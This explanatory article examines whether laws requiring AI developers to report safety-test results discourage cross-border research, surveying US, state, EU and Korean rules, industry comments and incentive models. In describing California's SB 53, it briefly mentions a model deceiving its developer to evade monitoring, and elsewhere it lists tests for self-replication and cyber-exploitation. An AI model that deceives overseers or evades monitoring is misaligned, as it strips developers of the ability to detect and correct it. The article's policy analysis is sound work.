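# Whether mandatory AI safety-test reporting deters international research collaboration

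## What must be reported, and what counts as international research collaboration

In AI safety-test reporting, a developer tells a government, the public or both what it found when it tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. Reporting was once voluntary, but since 2024 the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report safety information in some form. Some industry groups object that such laws discourage researchers, companies and institutes in different countries from working together. Supporters answer that published results give foreign researchers and the public evidence they could not otherwise get.

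People who argue about whether mandatory reporting deters collaboration often have different duties and different kinds of collaboration in mind. In a typical exchange in Britain in December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal testing requirement. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that a British law without counterparts elsewhere could restrict access to technology developed overseas. Reynolds was talking about a duty to submit models for testing and the risk of British customers losing foreign products. Even if he was right, that would not show whether publishing test results makes a laboratory in Toronto less willing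 to work with one in Oxford.

The case for disclosure has a similar gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's law as a way for governments to avoid the risks of locking in bad rules by regulating early or leaving the public exposed by waiting. The law makes companies disclose evidence and gives officials the means to check it. The main benefit the paper describes is better policy. Any gain for researchers abroad would be a by-product and would need separate evidence.

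### A test and its result

A safety test evaluates whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, says in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that testers look for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or making it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

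One example of a test result comes from Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, and the White House briefly explored government review of such models before deployment.

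If a safety test shows that a model can find flaws in operating systems, the company can disclose that finding in several forms. Stating only that the model has this ability is fairly safe. Publishing a list of the flaws is dangerous until someone has fixed them. The risk of sharing the testers' prompts and tools falls somewhere in between, since another laboratory could use them to repeat the test and an attacker could perhaps use them to repeat the attack. It therefore matters a good deal which of these a law requires the company to disclose, and to whom.

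### Four duties that the debate merges

Under a confidential filing duty, the developer sends its report to a government body and nobody publishes it. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, also exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A California Assembly bill analysis records an amendment that removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made them confidential.

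Public disclosure means that anyone can read the results, or at least a summary of them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. A researcher in Seoul can read the published results without permission, but may not be able to rerun the test, because a summary need not include the test materials.

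A developer files an incident report when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, whether or not any test predicted it. In the text of the law that AGORA reproduces, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the same law, a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only outside an evaluation that testers designed to bring out that behaviour. Deception inside such an evaluation is a test result and falls under the rules for test results.

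Giving a government a model to test before release is a much larger demand than reporting test results, because officials can then find problems the developer missed. In the United States this remains voluntary. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a June 2026 order under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

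In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law, with separate headings for statutory powers of access to models, safety evidence before release, and mandatory incident reporting. This separation is worth keeping because objections to one requirement do not carry over to the others. A company might reasonably fear that a government laboratory will leak an unreleased model, but that is not a reason to oppose a two-page public summary.

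Safety information can also be shared beyond government without being made public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that details of training and deployment go only to governments, while test results and incident reports also go to other participating developers and independent experts. They acknowledged that the two categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave safely is also part of what makes the model useful, so a rival would want to see it for both reasons.

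### Five kinds of collaboration

Co-authored papers are the easiest kind of joint work to see and count, because they list names, affiliations and dates. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues, for example, has ten authors, who worked at universities, research institutes and one AI company, Google DeepMind, in Canada, Britain and the United States. But papers appear months or years after the work began, and plenty of joint work never ends in a paper.

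In an open-source project, people in several countries contribute code, data or testing tools to something anyone can download. Contributors may never meet or sign an agreement. Such projects can report safety tests and still be open. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government decide which powerful models need testing before developers make their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) widely available. It also recommended making the results public as far as possible.

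Joint testing by AI security institutes is collaboration between governments. These institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are public bodies that test advanced models. The American and British institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. Joint testing requires a developer willing to supply the model and two governments willing to share what they learn.

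Giving foreign testers access to unreleased models takes only one institute or research group in a different country from the developer. A government can block this access without any reporting law. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had withdrawn a request to American developers not to share new models with AISI before release. Such access also closely resembles a duty to hand over a model, which causes some of the confusion. An American company that lends a model to British testers by choice is collaborating, but if a British statute compelled the loan, the company would be complying with the law. Compelled loans would still raise a count of "models shared abroad", even if goodwill had collapsed.

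International collaboration also includes exchanges of staff or data. A researcher might spend half a year at a partner institute, or one laboratory might send another its test questions and the transcripts of a model's answers. Immigration rules, privacy law and export controls all affect such work, and few of these exchanges leave a public record.

A reporting duty may not push all five in the same direction. A law could make a company more wary of sharing an unreleased model with foreign researchers, while the published results lead to new papers abroad.

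### From the 2023 order to state, European and Asian laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first American duty to report red-team results. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected them, and report their red-team results. Until the government's standards agency wrote testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could lower the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

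Under the order's provisional compute threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports went to the federal government, and section 4.2 did not require anyone to publish them.

Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This was probably the more worrying part of the order for research groups outside the United States, although it did not concern test results. Complaints about "the reporting requirements" of 2023 can refer to either the cloud rules or the reporting of test results.

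In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to formalise the developers' reporting duty. Donald Trump ended that duty on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, by revoking Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order as one of 78 revoked orders and memoranda, and the stated reasons concern diversity programmes, borders, climate policy and regulation in general. The document gives no reason specific to AI and does not mention research collaboration. A later order, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces in part, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

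States then took over, with California enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and New York its RAISE Act on 19 December. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to *The new frontier* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, a requirement that Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, found nowhere else in the United States. Although the order that introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations is no longer in force, CSIS describes the threshold as still the reference point for most state bills. In Congress, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national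 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry.

Between 2023 and 2026, the main American reporting duty shifted from confidential filing under the federal order to largely public disclosure under state laws. Evidence that companies disliked the 2023 order would therefore not show that the current laws deter them or their foreign partners.

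### What "deters" would mean

The claim that a reporting duty deters collaboration is causal. It means that less collaboration takes place in a given year with the duty in force than would have taken place that year without it. The duty's effect is the difference between these two amounts, but nobody can observe both, because the duty is either in force that year or not.

Suppose laboratories publish 100 papers with foreign co-authors in the year before a new law and 120 in the year after. These figures are not enough to tell whether the law raised or lowered the count, because that depends on how many papers the laboratories would have published without it. If they would have published 140, the law reduced the count by 20, but if they would have published only 110, it added ten.

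The usual remedy is a comparison group, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If similar laboratories not covered by the law increased their joint papers by 40% over the same period, then 140 is a decent guess at Y₀. The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law, which is hard to believe for frontier AI. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom publish their training compute, but the covered companies are still few, and they are richer, more secretive and more exposed to politics than the laboratories one would compare them with.

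The law may also affect the comparison group. A university's lawyers might over-comply, advising against a foreign partnership because of a law that does not apply to the university. If uncovered laboratories pull back in this way, the comparison will understate how much the law deters collaboration. If uncovered researchers instead start new international projects because they can now read the published results, the covered companies will appear to have fallen behind, and the comparison will overstate the deterrent effect.

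Y₀ also includes some reporting. The California legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law makes reporting compulsory, which may be a small change for a company that already published a long safety document with each model.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended the reporting duty for every covered company on the same day, leaving no similar company still under the duty to compare them with. The new administration also changed much else in American AI policy in the same months, which makes the effect of the revocation hard to isolate. And because the filings were confidential, an outside researcher cannot easily establish who had been reporting what.

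Collaborations that never started are the hardest to count. If a company decides not to approach a foreign institute, no database records the decision. Researchers can survey people about such decisions, but those best placed to answer often work for organisations with a stake in the law, and they may not know whether they would have gone ahead without it.

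## What industry groups have argued

Much of the written argument about AI reporting and cross-border work dates from 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed two sets of reporting rules. The January proposal covered cloud companies' foreign customers, and the September proposal covered developers' models and safety tests. Industry groups objected to both, but they warned about losing foreign business far more in response to the cloud rules. They mostly complained that the safety-test reports would take too long to write and might leak.

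### The September 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to developers of the most powerful models on 26 January 2024. A rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have required such reports every quarter. Anyone it covered would have had to notify the bureau of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months.

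The same applied to computing clusters, large groups of linked chips, that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold. Real clusters would take longer because they never reach that speed.

The notification was only an email. The bureau would then send questions on the topics listed in Biden's order, including red-team results and what the company had done about any problems the testers found. The company would have 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the survey, bars officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

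The bureau applied the duty to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and American organisations, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres could count as companies. A German researcher visiting Boston was therefore covered in principle, but would have nothing to report without a training run or cluster above the threshold. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies had passed the threshold, all of them rich technology companies.

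One estimate put the reporting work at 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time per quarter.

The proposal was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110 and lost its basis when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The comments on it are therefore predictions about a quarterly system that nobody had used, although companies that had answered the January survey knew roughly what the work involved.

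### Objections to cost and leaks

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American businesses, surveyed its members and concluded that the bureau's estimate was too low. Staff who run the computers, test the models, forecast demand and give legal advice would all have to contribute to each report. The Chamber asked for one report a year instead of four. It also mistook 333 hours for the most the bureau expected any company to spend. That figure is the lowest possible average, found by dividing the total hours by the largest possible number of companies. If only five companies had to report, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

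Two technology trade associations made much the same case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, and asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, added that frequent reports could burden start-ups, though the bureau believed only large companies could reach the thresholds for reporting. None of the three groups gave its own estimate of the hours. Their members would have to do the work, which gives the groups a reason to exaggerate it but also means they probably know better than the bureau how much is involved.

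All three groups wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request. SIIA also objected to sending them by email, because someone who broke into one inbox could find both an encrypted file and its password.

None of the industry groups claimed that reporting would discourage companies from working with foreign researchers. This is only weak evidence that their members had no such worry, because the bureau had asked specifically about the reporting schedule, data storage and thresholds, and the groups mostly answered those questions. SIIA came closest to the subject when it urged the bureau to align its rules with the European Union's code of practice and the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Companies operating in several countries could then avoid reporting the same things in different ways. A company could want common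 rules for this reason and still be willing to work with foreign partners.

### Open-source contributors in other countries

The Center for Data Innovation made the cross-border claim in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and promotes policies that favour data-driven innovation. It pointed out that companies would have to report who owned and possessed a model's weights, which is often unclear in open-source projects. It argued that many contributors work "informally or across borders" and are not equipped for legal paperwork, so a central reporting duty could discourage them from taking part and slow the sharing of improvements.

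The center cited no survey to support this, nor any project that had lost contributors or earlier rule that had driven people away. It did not oppose reporting as such. It thought that data on the American AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and it asked the bureau to adjust the reporting requirement for open-source models.

The center also recommended selecting models by performance, because a model trained with less computation can be more dangerous than a larger one. This might have made matters worse for the loose groups of volunteers it wanted to protect. Such a group is very unlikely to have the computers for a run of 10^26 operations, but it could more easily produce a smaller model that performs well enough to fall under a performance test.

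Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, gave the example of an American programmer who contributes in their free time to a large open-source AI project that later passes the reporting threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project or where that person is, and has no control over what it does next. Mozilla asked what this programmer would have to report. It warned that unclear coverage could have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear the consequences of a rule.

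The proposal partly answers the question. It covers American citizens, but the duty falls on a person who conducts a large training run or comes to possess a large cluster. A volunteer who writes some of the code in the evenings probably does neither, but might not want to rely on that reading without a lawyer. Mozilla was describing over-compliance, and the clear guidance it requested from the bureau could have removed much of the problem.

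Mozilla cited a Harvard Business School working paper that put the economic value of open-source software above $8 trillion. This figure gives an idea of how much could be lost, but not of how likely a reporting rule was to cause the loss. Mozilla's strongest language about obstructing research concerned export controls on open models, which the proposal did not directly discuss.

Mozilla has a stake in open-source AI. It depends on tens of thousands of volunteers around the world and has committed $30 million to research and development and $35 million to technology start-ups. Yet it wanted the bureau to ask companies about their training data and about red-team tests for bias and security flaws. It hoped the government would share what it learned about vulnerabilities with open-source developers. Such reporting could help international projects.

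The rule's eventual reach into open-source work depended on how the bureau adjusted the threshold. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months, so that ordinary projects would not fall under a rule meant for frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, also wanted regular reviews, but expected that the bureau might have to lower the threshold. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or about 1.25 × 10^25. If the bureau lowered the threshold to keep up, the rule would gradually cover smaller groups.

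### What supporters wanted

Several organisations that work on AI risk backed the proposal. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called it "thoughtfully limited in scope". METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It was also a research partner of Britain's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. At least one organisation that collaborated across borders therefore welcomed the reporting requirement and raised no concerns about its own partnerships. However, METR stood to gain, because demand for its work would probably rise if companies had to report more test results.

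The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) disagreed with the trade associations about cost. It agreed with the bureau that compliance would cost very little compared with building a large model or running a cluster. Both sides could be right, because a few thousand hours of skilled work is a nuisance for the people who must do it but a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget.

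Some supporters wanted to go further. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the raw data from red-team exercises, including results that testers had set aside as flukes. Chaudhry also wanted companies to describe the testers' expertise and financial ties without naming the testers, and to report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week.

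These groups based their arguments mainly on American national security, and their proposals would have given researchers abroad little information. MIRI suggested three levels of secrecy, with the results of dangerous-capability tests in the middle level, available to government agencies and trusted partners but not necessarily the public. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed somewhat more openness in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It wanted the bureau to become a clearing house that sorted safety information and sent it to others who needed it, with guidelines on who could receive what.

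MIRI wanted companies to describe how they prevented sensitive information or technology from passing to foreign entities, particularly when employees left. This request could have hindered collaboration more than anything on the bureau's own list of topics, because a company that had to respond every three months might well have become more careful about hiring foreign staff or lending researchers to an institute abroad. The industry groups did not discuss this possibility in their comments.

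Two of these ten comments, from the Center for Data Innovation and Mozilla, raised the effect on contributors in different countries. The ten are only part of the record and exclude the comment from Hugging Face (2024), which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. None of the ten came from a company training models near the threshold. Still, the count suggests that the cross-border objection came mainly from advocates of open-source software and was not businesses' main complaint.

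### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The January proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was much more directly about foreigners. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This requirement carried out an order Trump signed in January 2021. A second part carried out the cloud provision of Biden's order and applied to any foreign customer whose use of the service could result in training a large, potentially dangerous model.

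BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, said that in such a report a cloud company would give the customer's name, address and source of payment, the expected size and dates of the training run, and how the customer trained and protected the model. BSA pointed out that cloud companies often do not have this information, because they limit their own access to customers' data to keep it private. Criminal penalties went up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

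In its comment on the cloud rules, SIIA (2024) predicted that many foreign customers would refuse to share details of their training, which they regard as business secrets. Those customers could instead move their work to a foreign provider or to their own computers. SIIA also thought the wording would lead providers to question almost all their foreign customers, because the bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and almost any purchase of computing power "could" at some point lead to a large model.

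SIIA estimated that the identity checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It took the share of revenue that American banks spent on checking customers in 2019 (about 5.2%, or $25 billion) and applied it to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. But there is little reason to think that cloud companies would spend the same share as banks. SIIA stressed in the same comment that banks' checks rest on an international system of money-laundering law that has no equivalent for cloud computing.

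BSA also objected that keeping customer records for two years went against the principle, important to European allies, of collecting no more data than necessary. SIIA thought the rule could undermine the agreement under which companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States.

These warnings are easier to believe than the one about open-source volunteers, because a customer who dislikes a rule can switch providers. But they were still predictions, since the rule was not in force. The trade groups' members also stood to lose revenue if customers left. Losing a customer would not necessarily end a collaboration, though. If researchers in Paris and Stanford move their joint project from an American cloud to a French one, the American company loses a sale but the project continues.

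BSA suggested limiting reporting to customers who used very large amounts of computation, such as 10^26 operations, and having those customers report to the American government themselves. It also proposed an international framework in which developers would report their computation to their home governments, which would share the information with one another.

### Britain's argument in 2026

In December 2026, Britain's business secretary warned that the country could lose foreign technology if it passed a testing law without counterparts abroad, Business Quarter reported. SIIA and BSA had also objected in 2024 that one country's rules would drive business elsewhere, complaining that only American cloud companies would have to question their customers. In the British case the risk falls on users rather than sellers, because a developer that found the rules too troublesome could decline to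 offer its model there.

The business secretary has good reason to take that risk seriously, because the department wants British businesses to have the best available tools. Evidence for the warning would include models that developers released late in Britain, or not at all, because of a testing law. Such cases would show that compulsory testing can delay products or keep them out of a country, but not that a duty to report results has the same effect.

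## How a reporting duty could reduce or increase collaboration

A duty to report safety tests could deter partners from a joint project because reports take time to write and might reveal trade secrets or name people who don't want to be named. Partners might also worry that a government will restrict the results, that their countries will have different requirements, or that someone will use the report to sue them. But they would also be able to read everyone else's reports, which could make some projects cheaper or easier to start. Lawmakers can weaken most of the deterrents, but usually by making less information public.

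### Staff time

When a developer and a foreign institute test a model together, people on both sides may have to explain how they ran the tests, get lawyers to check the report and answer officials' questions. Kolt and colleagues list a lack of resources for this work among the obstacles to their reporting proposal. The work would burden small groups most, because a report on one model takes about as long to write in a laboratory of ten people as in a company of thousands.

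A size threshold, such as 10^26 operations, exempts developers of smaller models from reporting, but the public then learns nothing about those models through the law, even if one turns out to be dangerous.

### Trade secrets

A description of a test can help competitors improve their own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, but it also makes the model better at many ordinary tasks. A foreign laboratory with a new technique of this kind might not want to use it in a test that its partner has to report.

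The law can let developers redact such passages. Readers then have to trust that the redactions protect a secret rather than hide a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors see the confidential material. The public would get a summary or redacted version of the auditors' report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version.

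Competitors can learn something from even a carefully redacted report. If a company reports that its model can break into well-protected computers, other companies learn that they may be falling behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how this affects voluntary warnings. In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a dangerous ability can warn the public so that defenders can protect themselves, but a rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Laboratories that are further ahead lose more if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

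In one numerical example, among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. When Ding adds the option of telling defenders in confidence, about 31% of the advanced laboratories and 33% of the others report their findings, either publicly or in confidence, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings.

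Compulsory publication has the opposite effect. In the same example, advanced laboratories produce 70% of dangerous findings, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory is above 60%. When warnings are voluntary, enough advanced laboratories stay silent to keep that chance at 60%, and the rival may or may not speed up. If a law made every laboratory publish, the chance would be 70% and the rival would always speed up.

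Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the model does not include a foreign partner. A company would have to publish the result whether it ran the test alone or with others, so the duty does not directly penalise collaboration. It could still lead the company to run fewer such tests, including joint ones. Confidential filing would ease the company's fear of publication, but researchers abroad could not read the results.

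### Named partners

A foreign institute may not want its name attached to a model that later causes harm. Researchers with partners in a rival country have more to worry about. Bucknall and colleagues report that national guidance tends to ask these researchers to check their partners against sanctions lists and look into possible military links. A public report that names them could prompt further questions from an employer or a ministry. This could affect quite a few researchers, since China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so for the rest of the period covered by the paper's data.

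The simplest remedy is to leave names out of the reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from the versions that competitors and outside experts see, though they admit that the tests themselves may reveal the developer's identity. A law could treat foreign partners' names the same way, but readers would then find it harder to tell whether the testers had relevant expertise or depended on the developer for money.

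### Results that a government restricts

Once officials have a test result, they may classify it or tell the developer not to share it abroad. An institute in Ottawa could then lose access to findings it helped to produce. The government may have good reasons for restricting the result. For instance, testers may need to know the weak points of a country's power grid to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do.

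Bucknall and colleagues considered this problem for rival countries. They also worried that joint research might make AI more dangerous in general, help the rival more than one's own country, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They concluded that it is harder to cooperate on testing and shared computing infrastructure than on common procedures or ways to verify claims, such as how much computation someone used to train a model. Within testing, they thought it much safer to check together whether a model produces false or biased content than whether it can carry out cyberattacks.

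A government can also hold back results without any reporting law. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI, the American testing institute, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Confidential filing does not help here, because the government still receives the report. A law could require developers to file only a short summary, or let them tell only some agencies about a dangerous ability, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. Officials elsewhere might then miss something they needed to know. The law could instead guarantee developers the right to share their own results with existing partners. This would not reduce transparency, but security agencies would probably resist it.

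### Conflicting national rules

Partners in two countries may have to run different tests on the same model, or describe the same test in two ways for two deadlines. If one country requires them to publish something that the other requires them to keep secret, they cannot comply with both. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* calls the efforts of Japan, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations to set AI safety standards a "cacophony".

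Governments have solved a similar problem for chemicals by accepting one another's tests. According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, all 38 OECD members and seven other countries accept a safety test done properly in any one of them, which saves about €309 million a year. This works because laboratories follow the same test methods and quality standards. AI testers have only begun to develop such methods and standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) sets out how the European Union and Britain could align their ways of measuring AI risks so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

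Under mutual recognition, the public gets one report where it might have had two. If the country where the report is filed requires less detail, readers in the other country lose the extra detail their own law would have required. Nobody repeats the test either, so a mistake in it is more likely to go uncorrected.

### Legal liability

If a joint test finds a danger, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the report to show that the developer and its foreign partner knew about the danger. The partners could avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

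Economists have studied this problem for ordinary products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) considers firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their product is. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because the firm may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm has to publish bad news too, which makes the test worth less to it, so fewer firms pay for one. In a more extreme result from a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite, summarised in *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), firms test and disclose everything when disclosure is voluntary, and do not test at all when it is compulsory.

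Requiring the right tests would solve this problem, but the government can require only some of them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Similarly, an AI law might require tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but a developer and its foreign partner could still quietly drop an optional study of something else.

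The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on liability rules. If firms have to compensate customers for all harm, however careful they were, customers no longer need to care about the risk, so a bad test result does not hurt sales. In the model, compulsory disclosure then has no effect on testing. This fits AI only partly, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack is often not the developer's customer. Firms can also test too much. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that people who are allowed to withhold information can have too strong an incentive to gather it, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose.

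A safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability for what they report, would reduce the fear of lawsuits. But it would also make it harder for victims to prove their case, and the public would lose the evidence that comes out at trials. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours to cover only research and audits that are done in good faith and follow good practice.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that organisations will share less with one another if taking part in an information-sharing group can trigger a duty to report. The forum is an industry body whose members include Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so it has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. Still, a company might well hesitate to mention a half-understood problem to its partners if doing so starts a legal deadline.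 Exempting these conversations from the duty would protect them, but outsiders would then hear about such problems late or never.

### Competition law

Companies might avoid joint safety work even without a reporting duty, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that courts would probably allow most such work, including joint red-teaming and sharing incident reports, after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to pause developing dangerous models would be riskier, because courts usually treat agreements to restrict output as illegal whatever the reason. The possibility of an investigation or a private lawsuit may deter companies even from work that courts would allow.

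In December 2024, American officials withdrew guidelines that had explained since 2000 which joint projects between competitors they would accept. If two AI companies stopped working together in 2025, their lawyers may have been worried about the withdrawal, which makes it harder to blame reporting laws for a fall in collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025, though only models that were already public.

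Felstead proposes new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or an exemption like the one that lets companies warn one another about cyberattacks. Compulsory publication might also help a little. The main antitrust rule applies to agreements, and competitors that publish results to comply with a law have not made an agreement. They can read one another's findings with less legal risk than if they had arranged a private exchange.

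### What partners gain from other people's reports

If a developer publishes its model's results on a test of biological knowledge, a university in Nairobi may not have to pay for the same test. It could then spend the money on an unanswered question, perhaps with the developer as a partner. This works only if the report describes the test in enough detail. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, a bare statement that a review took place gives outsiders no information about what the evaluators found.

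Published results let a foreign institute check a developer's claims before agreeing to work together. If the institute repeats part of a test and gets a similar result, it has some reason to trust the other results. If the results differ, the institute and the developer have a specific discrepancy to investigate together.

Without a law, developers are likely to publish too little, because they pay for the report while others get most of the benefit. Suppose ten companies each need $50,000 to write up their tests, and each report saves every other company $10,000. A report would save the other nine $90,000 in total, but nobody would write one because the company that writes it saves nothing. If a law made all ten publish, each would spend $50,000 and save $90,000. With only five companies, each would save $40,000 and so lose $10,000 overall, although universities and foreign institutes could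 still benefit.

Kolt and colleagues propose a voluntary reporting system in which only developers that contribute reports receive them. This would stop companies from benefiting without contributing, but it would also exclude small foreign developers with nothing to report.

### When a project goes ahead

Partners can compare these gains and losses for a particular project. Let B be what they expect to gain from it after paying the ordinary costs. G is what other people's compulsory reports add to that gain, for example by saving them tests. On the other side, R is the extra cost of reporting, q is the added chance that a sensitive result gets out, and L is what they would lose if it did. The project is worth doing if

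B + G > R + qL

Without the duty, a project is worth doing whenever B is above zero. The duty stops a project only if B is positive but no larger than R + qL − G, so a very valuable project remains worthwhile under almost any reporting rule. If G is larger than R + qL, the duty can make worthwhile some projects that otherwise would not be.

The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that reporting would take each company 333 hours a year. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to about $50,000, or a quarter of the budget of a $200,000 university project. If there is also a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the partners $1 million, their total expected cost (R + qL) is $60,000. They would cancel if they expected to gain only $30,000 from the project. If other people's reports also saved them $40,000 of testing, their total gain would be $70,000 and they would go ahead.

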